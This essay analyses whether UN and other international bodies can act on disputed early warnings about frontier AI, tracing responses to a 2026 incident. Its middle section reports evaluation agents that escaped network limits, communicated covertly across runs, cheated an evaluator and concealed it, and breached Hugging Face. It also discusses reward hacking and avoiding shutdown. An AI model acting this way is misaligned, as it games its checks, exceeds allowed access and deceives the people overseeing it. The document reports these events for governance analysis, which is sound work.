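# Whether international AI bodies can act on contested early warnings of serious harm

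## What a contested warning is, and which international bodies could act on one

An early warning is a claim, made before serious harm occurs, that the harm is likely enough to justify acting now. Governments receive such warnings about epidemics, wars and pollutants, often from officials or scientists who cannot yet prove them. In recent years, governments have also received warnings about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some concern misuse, such as helping people make a biological weapon. Others concern loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the leading models, but the harm could cross borders, so the warnings tend to reach international bodies.

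One such warning, in July 2026, involved a real event. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. An AI agent is a program that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal with little human oversight. These agents came from an evaluation at OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT. By then the UN had two AI bodies, both less than a year old, and several older organisations also dealt with AI. Whether any of them can act in time on a warning that experts still dispute depends a good deal on their rules.

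### Three disputes about a warning

A contested warning is an early warning that informed people dispute, whether over its facts, its interpretation or the proposed response. In public argument, people often mix these disputes together, but each has a different remedy.

In a dispute over facts, people disagree about what is happening. One example is whether young people are already losing jobs to AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts ("the UN Panel"), cites two findings in its preliminary report. Among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while the effect in Danish data was near zero. The UN Panel takes the difference as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. That may well be right, but a minister who asks whether the harm is real still gets two answers. More and better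 data could narrow this kind of dispute.

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about what it means. For example, everyone may accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One interpretation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. A more serious one is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, which they pursue against instructions and conceal. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes both interpretations, and both could be true.

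Governments may also disagree about what to do. A government could accept the graver reading and still reject an international remedy. A US representative named Lovelace objected to how the UN had chosen the Panel. Inquirer Plus reported her saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to the influence of authoritarian regimes. Experiments on AI agents will not resolve that objection, because it concerns who should hold power.

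### What counts as acting

A body that publishes a report and a body that orders a company to stop have both "acted" in some sense. It helps to divide the word into five steps:

1. Assess: examine the evidence and publish a judgement of it.
2. Declare: state formally, in the body's own name, that the danger calls for action now.
3. Convene states: bring governments together to deal with the matter.
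4. Recommend: tell governments or companies what they should do.
5. Bind: put them under a legal duty to do it.

The steps on the ladder run from least to most constraining. A body does not have to take them in order, and it may have the power to take one step without the power to take less constraining ones.

The warning-response gap is the failure of decision-makers to act in time on a warning they have received. Inaction is a missed alarm if the harm comes, and action is a false alarm if the harm was never coming, but nobody can be sure beforehand which case they face. People also disagree about what causes the gap. *‘The science is here’* (UN News, 2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, launching the UN Panel's report on 1 July 2026 with the words "We can no longer say we did not know", which implies that the cause was ignorance. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist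 who co-chairs the Panel, saw the problem as one of attention. She argued that careful, hedged warnings are quiet by nature and lose to louder claims, according to the machine transcript of the launch, the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. A reporter from the news agency AFP suggested that explaining the science may not be enough, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, was doing that thirty years ago "and it didn't work".

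The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting on weak evidence, which may prove needless, and waiting for strong evidence, which may come too late. The UN Panel takes its account of the dilemma from the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who is also the Panel's other co-chair. Every regulator of a new technology has met some version of it. AI makes it worse because the systems change faster than researchers can study them. Bengio remarked at the launch that studies of AI and jobs take one or two years. The Panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks which leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that trend holds, then by the time such a study appears, the newest systems can handle tasks somewhere between three and 64 times as long as those of the systems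 it examined. (Bengio was careful to add that some researchers expect a plateau, though he knew of no evidence for one.)

Waiting may not produce stronger evidence. The UN Panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that models may detect when they are being tested and perform differently. It still judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to harder tests, monitoring after release and incident reports. The precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is not by itself a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm, is one way to choose between acting and waiting. But the dilemma is about facts and what they portend, and more evidence may not settle a disagreement between states about who should decide.

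### The bodies that exist

Seven bodies or processes could plausibly receive a warning about frontier AI. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created two of them: the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. The others include the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes that test AI models; the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies; and the G7, a group of seven large ones.

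| Body | Who can start a procedure | Agreement it needs | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | The Panel itself, by choosing to write a thematic brief | No voting rule; in practice, broad consensus among 40 members | Assess |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Nobody at short notice; it meets once a year | None for the Co-Chairs' summary; consultations among states in 2027 are to seek "common understandings" | Convene states |
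| International AI Safety Report | The chair and authors, under a mandate from governments | Authors seek consensus and can note dissent (rules of the early editions) | Assess |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Member institutes | Agreement among the institutes that take part | Assess |
| OECD | Member governments or the organisation's Secretary-General | Consensus of members, any of which may abstain | Bind its members in law; on AI, it has so far recommended |
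| G7 process | Chiefly the government that holds the yearly presidency | Consensus of the members | Recommend |
| UN Security Council | Any UN member state, or the UN Secretary-General | Nine of 15 votes and no veto by a permanent member | Bind |

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose duties on every state, but it must first find a threat to international peace, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto that finding. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so nine members can put a subject on the agenda even if a permanent member objects. Nine members could therefore secure a meeting about a contested AI warning, but the United States or China could still veto any order.

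The OECD's founding convention lets its members adopt binding decisions, but its 2019 AI Principles are a non-binding recommendation. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7. The G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and a framework for companies to report how they follow it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the framework was updated in May 2026. The texts from the G7 leaders' meeting at Évian in June did not mention the process.

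So the bodies that can start work on their own initiative can only make assessments. The two with binding powers need either the consent of the states whose companies build frontier AI or the membership of a state that does not belong. Declaring a threat is the step least provided for. The Security Council can formally determine that a threat exists, and G7 leaders can issue any joint declaration they agree on, but no expert body in the table has a procedure for declaring one. At the July launch, Guterres, rather than the Panel, told governments "do not wait", but his statement triggered no action.

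The rules of these bodies also lack a trigger with a default action, meaning an event that starts a procedure and a step that follows unless someone decides against it. The closest thing is the alert procedure in the EU's AI Act, which covers only one region.

### What the UN Panel may do

Under resolution 79/325, the Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their task is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Assembly gave them no power to inspect a laboratory, demand documents or test a model. If a company holds the evidence for a warning, the Panel has to work from what the company or an outside investigator publishes.

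The Assembly also confined the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. In its preliminary report, the Panel interprets this as excluding autonomous weapons, as well as malicious uses of chemical and biological technology insofar as they concern the military. The mandate would therefore cover a warning that a criminal group was using AI to make a pathogen, but not the same warning about an army.

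Most of the Panel's duties follow a calendar. It writes one summary report a year and presents it at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel may also write thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". This is the only provision suited to an urgent warning, and the Panel used it on 21 September 2026 for a brief on the Hugging Face incident.

All of this output must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In practice, the Panel picks subjects that bear on decisions and sets out the evidence and the available instruments, but does not advise which to use. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the Panel's ability to supply evidence. He said that truth suffers when it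 is mixed with preferences, and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summaries. Ressa added that the rule makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

This reasoning has some merit, since a panel that told the United States what to do would probably lose the American readers it most needs. Ressa then told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", at the Global Dialogue. But the Assembly had set up the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss", and its terms of reference did not include making recommendations, so neither body has that task. The General Assembly could make recommendations itself, since the Charter lets it do so by vote, but nothing in resolution 79/325 obliges it to respond to a finding of the Panel.

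The line is also less clear than the co-chairs claim, because the UN Panel's wording suggests which way its members lean. The Panel describes a UN-based platform for talks among developers, states and scientists as "one promising option", and writes that more sustained processes "are needed".

### How the Panel handles disagreement

The members wrote the preliminary report in about six weeks, using data through May 2026. Its central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and cited laboratory cases in which systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define the thresholds themselves and no outside party verifies them. More than 40 types of governance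 instrument exist, but few measure their own effect.

The report also lists subjects on which the Panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". These include job losses, the extent to which AI helps non-state groups make biological or chemical weapons, and whether existing governance instruments work.

Resolution 79/325 contains no rule on votes or dissent, so how the Panel's 40 members reached agreement matters for contested warnings. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a negotiator for the developing countries explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and settled for a vague text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed an advisory council that would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by a two-thirds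 majority, with dissenting opinions noted.

The Panel worked out its own method, which Bengio described to the General Assembly in June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members split into seven working groups by theme, each with a volunteer facilitator who had no more say than other members. Members could read any group's drafts and attend any group's meetings, and the whole Panel met weekly. A smaller editorial group, formed at a retreat in Madrid in April, made urgent drafting decisions.

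According to its disclaimer, the resulting text represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. Ressa acknowledged to the Assembly that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the group worked toward the middle ground, and governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

A statement limited to what every Panel member accepts is useful for persuading a doubtful government, because it is hard to dismiss what experts from China, Russia, the United States and Burkina Faso all agree on. It is poorly suited to a contested warning, which by definition not all of them accept. Such a warning will tend to appear in weakened form, as an evidence gap, or not at all, and readers cannot tell whether three members or thirty wanted a stronger statement. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary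 Report* (2026) makes a similar complaint, arguing that the Panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus but published a smoothed consensus instead. The criticism seems fair for the Panel's overall judgements, although the Panel does list where evidence is missing.

The International AI Safety Report began with a better rule, which required authors to state where experts agree and to acknowledge where and why they do not. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* set out this rule. An advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN helped the chair develop the text, and the government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel* provided for dissenting views where differences persisted. A minister reading such a report could at least learn what experts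 disagreed about and why.

### What the Global Dialogue produced in Geneva

The Panel's findings reach governments mainly through the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for up to two days a year. The Panel presents its annual report to the plenary, governments and others discuss the report and a set of themes, and two Co-Chairs write a summary. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the Dialogue has no binding outputs and that states do not negotiate the summary, which reduces its political weight. The lack of negotiation also means that no state can block the summary.

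The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues refer to all 193 member states, but that seems to be the number invited. More than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

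Governments and other groups had already disagreed over priorities during the preparations. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means developing the skills, computing power and institutions that poorer countries lack. Most other groups put safety first. This dispute is over what to do, and it directly affects warnings because many of the governments in the room had come mainly to discuss access to AI rather than its dangers.

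The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" in the Co-Chairs' summary. The first is that AI holds promise but has wide-ranging implications. The second is that divides in infrastructure, data and skills persist and call for investment. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions loss of control, or what states should do if an urgent warning arrives between sessions.

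The most concrete idea to come out of Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing governance initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that it could help smaller countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk classes and compatible incident reports, and cites a Costa Rican suggestion to reach a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Compatible incident reports would be useful because they would make one country's warning understandable in another. But the paper concedes that the approach cannot bind the United States or China.

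Governments did not discuss the breach at the session because it closed before Hugging Face disclosed the incident. Under the resolution, the Co-Chairs of the next Dialogue will consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities, which would be the first text from this process that states have agreed. The President of the General Assembly appointed those Co-Chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, on 16 October 2026. The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about ten months after the Geneva session. Tanner and colleagues note that its current mandate provides for no sessions after that.

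## How international bodies responded to the AI agent incident of 2026

The breach of Hugging Face was the first warning about a specific event to reach the new UN bodies, and it was fairly easy compared with other contested warnings. Investigators established the main facts within six weeks, so people argued mostly about what those facts meant for more capable systems. Even so, the first international responses came only on 21 September 2026, 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. None of the five notable responses by 9 November seems to have created a new legal duty for a government or company.

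### What the agents did, and who knew

The incident took place during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July 2026. AI agents got past network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the UN Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

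The Panel does not say which day this activity began. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) places the attack on 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to disclose it, on 16 July, between 46 and 76 days after the activity began. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

During those weeks, governments had only general warnings. In its preliminary report of 1 July, the Panel cited laboratory cases of AI systems breaking their instructions. The agents at OpenAI were already doing this by then. Delegates discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

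The Panel has no right to demand evidence, so it then had to wait for others to publish theirs. METR published its investigation, the fullest outside account, on 26 August, 41 days after the disclosure, and the Panel issued its brief 26 days later. That seems quick for a body of part-time experts.

| Response | Date (2026) | Days since first activity | Days since disclosure | Highest step reached |
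|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel's brief | 21 September | 113–143 | 67 | Assess |
| Call for Control | 21 September | 113–143 | 67 | Recommend |
| Security Council meeting | 23 September | 115–145 | 69 | Convene states |
| US-China agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel | 25 September | 117–147 | 71 | Convene states (two of them) |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November | 162–192 | 116 | Recommend, with voluntary pledges |

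Four of the five responses came in the same working week, during the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when heads of government gather in New York. That week also overlapped with a Chinese state visit to Washington. The fifth response came on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The timing seems to have depended at least as much on the diplomatic calendar as on the evidence. This helped because the people with authority to sign agreements were already travelling to the same places, but a response to a breach disclosed in October might have taken much longer.

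The delay also matters because the systems kept improving. If the trend the Panel cites held, the software tasks that leading systems could complete grew roughly 24 to 47% longer between the disclosure and the brief, and 46 to 94% longer between the disclosure and the Paris Declaration.

### What the UN Panel claimed and what it declined to predict

The Panel released the brief, its first, as an "advance unedited version". Panel members could do this because the UN does not review or approve their findings. The secretariat provides support but has no say over the science.

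In the UN Panel's press release, Yoshua Bengio said researchers had long held that loss of control needs three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three came together in a real system in the summer of 2026. A misaligned goal can arise in training. Developers reward an agent for good results, and the agent may learn to collect the reward without doing the task (reward hacking). It may also interfere with the process that gives out the reward (reward tampering). The Panel finds that greater capability can make this worse, because a more capable agent is better at finding loopholes and hiding what it does.

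If that is right, a developer cannot count on the problem shrinking as models improve, and a safeguard that works against today's agents might fail once an agent can understand it and plan around it. The Panel leaves open whether current designs would still work against such an agent. In its view, stopping the incident does not guarantee that humans will keep control of more capable agents.

The Panel's members separate what the incident shows from what might happen later, and they estimate neither the probability nor the timing of severe loss of control. They also refuse to treat their uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. In the press release they call neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation", and critics of the graver reading would draw roughly that conclusion and go no further. The press release also contains the sentence "the traditional model of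 safeguarding is unravelling", which is much more alarming than the summary on the Panel's website, where the incident illustrates "one possible route" to loss of control.

A government can use this brief to understand the incident, but would find it much harder to use in choosing a response. A minister weighing an expensive measure would want to know whether the experts put the risk closer to 1% or 30%. The brief gives no number, so ministers who want to act and ministers who want to wait can both cite it. An invented number would probably have been worse, though, and 40 people from different fields and countries may well have had no number they could honestly agree on.

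The members reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous systems and offered these practices as options, but made no recommendations. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI engineering, warned that incident reports, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

The Panel's most useful observation for international bodies is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This gives governments a reason to pool reports even if they disagree about what this incident means. The Panel also suggests that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security", the UN's term for threats that states handle jointly. This is an assessment and stops short of declaring that the threat has arrived.

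### The Call for Control

On the same day, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a statement that went further, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It does not name OpenAI or Hugging Face, but its signatories write that they have recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. They treat the facts as settled and do not address the dispute about what those facts mean. They conclude, "Industry, governments and society must act now."

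The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Their boldest request is that UN member states look into founding an international institution to set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

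That last clause is the closest any of the five responses came to a trigger with a default action. A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability, agreed in advance, at which some action is due. Here, the trigger would be crossing the threshold, and the default action would be a meeting of states. This is useful for a contested warning because states would have to meet even if they disagreed about the danger, and could debate it at the meeting.

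Under the clause, someone would still have to define the thresholds and measure whether a model had crossed them, two difficult tasks that developers now mostly do for their own models. It is also unclear whether such a rule would have caught the 2026 incident. The agents alarmed people by how they behaved during a test, and a threshold for measured ability might not have applied unless it also covered behaviour. The leaders asked states only to explore the idea and did not name a forum, a drafter or a date.

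Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the text by 21 September, and it stayed open for other leaders to endorse. Press reports of "22 countries" counted the names at the foot of the text, which include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The countries include Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council had signed by that date, nor had India, Japan or Brazil. No companies are listed because the signatories were addressing them, not inviting them to join.

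Leaders signed the Call as a shared statement, so it is a recommendation with some weight, but it placed no obligation even on the countries that signed. Its words "must act now" would count as a declaration if a body had issued them under its own rules.

### The Security Council meeting

Two days later, the UN Security Council met on AI. The chief executives of two rival developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, briefed the members, according to the Associated Press in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (September 2026). One of them led the company whose agents had carried out the attack, and he was an obvious person to ask. The Council has the strongest powers of any body in international law, but like the Panel, it depended on what developers chose to tell it.

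The Council had discussed similar issues a year earlier, on 24 September 2025. The United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It* records an open debate at which speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" and warned that its misuse could pose an existential threat. António Guterres told the members that AI was no longer a distant prospect. In 2026, unlike in 2025, the speakers had an actual case to discuss.

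The meeting does not seem to have produced a decision. When governments and companies listed the groundwork for their Paris text seven weeks later, they cited the Council's "meeting on AI" but no resolution or finding from it, though they would have had good reason to cite one. In any case, either the United States or China could have vetoed a finding that frontier AI threatened international peace.

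### The US-China channel

Meanwhile, China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping was then on a state visit to the United States, and by its end on 25 September the two governments had agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

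*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the nearly identical sentences the two governments published about a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and "SI incidents", because Donald Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence, while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" throughout. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", and Beijing expected it "in November". The difference in names probably matters little by itself, but neither sentence defines an incident, and an official deciding whether to use the channel would need a definition. Neither sentence mentions Hugging Face, so the talks may have had other origins.

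In November, the US and China were still setting up the channel. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, discussed it in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani agency Report, which worked from the official text of the speech, adds that each country would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

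This puts the duty on the government that is most likely to know about an incident, but that also has the most to lose by admitting it. In the July incident, the US government would first have had to hear about the breach from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and then decide that a breach between two companies headquartered in the United States was serious enough to report to China.

The channel has only two members, fewer than any other arrangement made that autumn, but it could matter most because almost all the leading developers are based in those two countries. Other countries would receive a notice only if one of the two passed it on.

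Another weakness is that the dialogue runs under the two countries' trade consultations, with Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in charge. A quarrel over tariffs or chips could easily delay a meeting about AI incidents. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site udn, gave 27 November as the date for the next session. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The trade truce between the countries lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

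When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump restated his opposition to global rules that could constrain AI on the same day. His government is apparently willing to discuss incidents with Beijing as long as the talks don't lead to an international body.

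### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers, with about 50 people joining by video. The resulting declaration was the last and most detailed of the autumn's texts, and the only one with provisions that deal directly with early warnings.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories call "the deployment of rapid alert systems" essential to prevent risks from cascading. They want these systems to build on existing incident response arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. They also "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of promptly telling one another about serious incidents in cybersecurity or the control of AI, and about "other material precursor signals of serious harm".

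A precursor signal is a sign that serious harm is becoming more likely, such as a near miss. Most incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong, but under this wording a company might report that agents in a test had begun to conceal their actions but had not yet broken into anything. In the 2026 case, the warning could in principle have come in May or June instead of July, if OpenAI had noticed the behaviour then and judged it "material". The signatories do not define that word, so whoever holds the information decides whether it applies.

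They envisage three routes for it: between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. None of these includes the UN Panel, although the Panel had pointed out seven weeks earlier that nobody sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. A signal could reach every signatory government without reaching the scientists the General Assembly appointed to interpret such signals.

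The wording on alerts is also weaker than in the rest of the text. Developers "commit" to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, where the 2026 incident happened. Policymakers "commit" to confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could matter for early warning because employees often know first. All the signatories "agree" to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. But they only recognise a value in sharing alerts, and they promise only to consider "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

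That is less than the Call's signatories had asked for in September. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. In the Call, they wanted states to explore creating an institution, but in Paris, where companies and more powerful governments also took part, they agreed only to explore whether a mechanism would be useful. The Paris text also dropped the threshold clause. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that it contained no shared risk limits.

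The number of signatories differs between the Dutch and Canadian government pages. The Dutch text lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society organisations. According to a note on the Canadian page, the text remained open and the list was being updated, which explains most of the difference.

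The wording differs too. In the Dutch text and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification, meaning checks by an outside party. It may reflect an earlier draft, in which case someone chose to add the word later. Elsewhere the text provides for outside checks through oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation, though developers promise to support evaluations of their models only "where appropriate".

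The United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion, and neither did China. Stanciuc points out that Google and Meta did not join, and neither list includes xAI or any Chinese developer. An alert system among the signatories would therefore include OpenAI, whose agents caused the incident, and its victim, Hugging Face, but not several of the companies most likely to be involved in the next incident.

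### What followed by the end of November

A first use of the Paris alert arrangements would be difficult to identify because the signatories did not set up a new system. They named no office to receive alerts and set no deadline for sending them. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement contained neither a timetable nor penalties. A company that called its national cybersecurity agency the morning after the Declaration would have been following it, but companies could already make such calls in July.

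Libnanews reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. It also reports that the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange on assessing risks but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. These positions suggest that shared tests may be achievable, but that agreeing on what to do when a model fails one would be harder.

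The G20, the group of large economies, is unlikely to do much while the United States holds its presidency. On 1 September, with the breach already public, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The presidency has also cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks and treats AI chiefly as an innovation issue (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026), and Trump and Xi are expected to talk there again. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront.

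The Call addressed its request for an institution to UN member states in general, so each can wait for another to act. The Global Dialogue next convenes on 3 May 2027, 291 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

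## The case for acting before the science is settled

The Call for Control states that governments "must act now", and António Guterres had already told them in July not to wait. Neither Guterres nor the leaders who signed the call claimed that scientists had settled how dangerous frontier AI is. They think governments should act anyway because the harm may be irreversible, evidence arrives more slowly than new capabilities, and early measures cost less than late ones.

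The case for acting early does not require catastrophe to be likely. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* quotes Yoshua Bengio saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users. Someone who puts the danger at 1% could agree with that. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), who make a legal case for a duty to regulate AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, write that most experts who warn of an existential threat do not call it probable but think it too uncertain to dismiss.

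Even a small chance of harm is worth worrying about if the harm is irreversible. Much safety law relies on correction after the fact. When a company causes damage, a court makes it pay, and other companies take more care. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think such liability already gives governments sufficient grounds to act. But they also quote the UN Panel's point that some losses may be too large for one firm to cover. A company that caused a catastrophe of that size would probably go bankrupt before it had paid its victims, and if humanity went extinct, no companies or courts would be left.

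The claim about slow evidence restates the evidence dilemma, and Guterres makes a political version of the same argument. In July he warned that governments and the public lose some of their say over AI as the technology moves ahead of any common rules (UN News, 2026).

The claim that acting early costs less has the weakest support. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, write that building guardrails before a disaster is "almost always cheaper" than repairing the damage, but they give no figures. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies on health and environmental hazards, provides more evidence. It reports that late action on known hazards led to millions of deaths and cases of disease, along with very large economic losses. But most of its cases are ones where authorities missed a warning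 that proved correct. If no disaster comes, the guardrails still cost something and there is no damage to repair. Early measures are cheaper on average only if the disaster is likely enough, and people disagree about how likely it is.

These people want fairly modest measures. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, propose an international AI agency that would keep a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and give governments a place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model, and a coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States and China. Guterres has been more cautious about institutions. He backed the UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach but "noted" the Call's request to explore creating a new body, according to dpa-AFX's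 *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

### Weak and strong precaution

This reasoning is usually called the precautionary principle. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) traces it to German law in the 1970s and finds no universally accepted definition. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on environment and development in 1992. Under it, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Declaration is not a treaty, and it concerns the environment, so anyone who applies it to AI has to argue for doing so.

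Principle 15 is a weak form of precaution, in which uncertainty is no excuse for delay. In the strong form, whoever proposes an activity must first prove that it is safe. Applied to frontier AI, the weak form means that a government could not refuse to require safety tests merely because experts disagree about loss of control. The strong form would bar a developer from training its next model until it had shown that the model would stay under control. If Bengio is right that nobody can guarantee this, the strong form amounts to a ban. His sentence is therefore easy to misuse. It describes what science cannot show, and a reader who takes the missing guarantee as a reason to stop has adopted the strong form without saying so.

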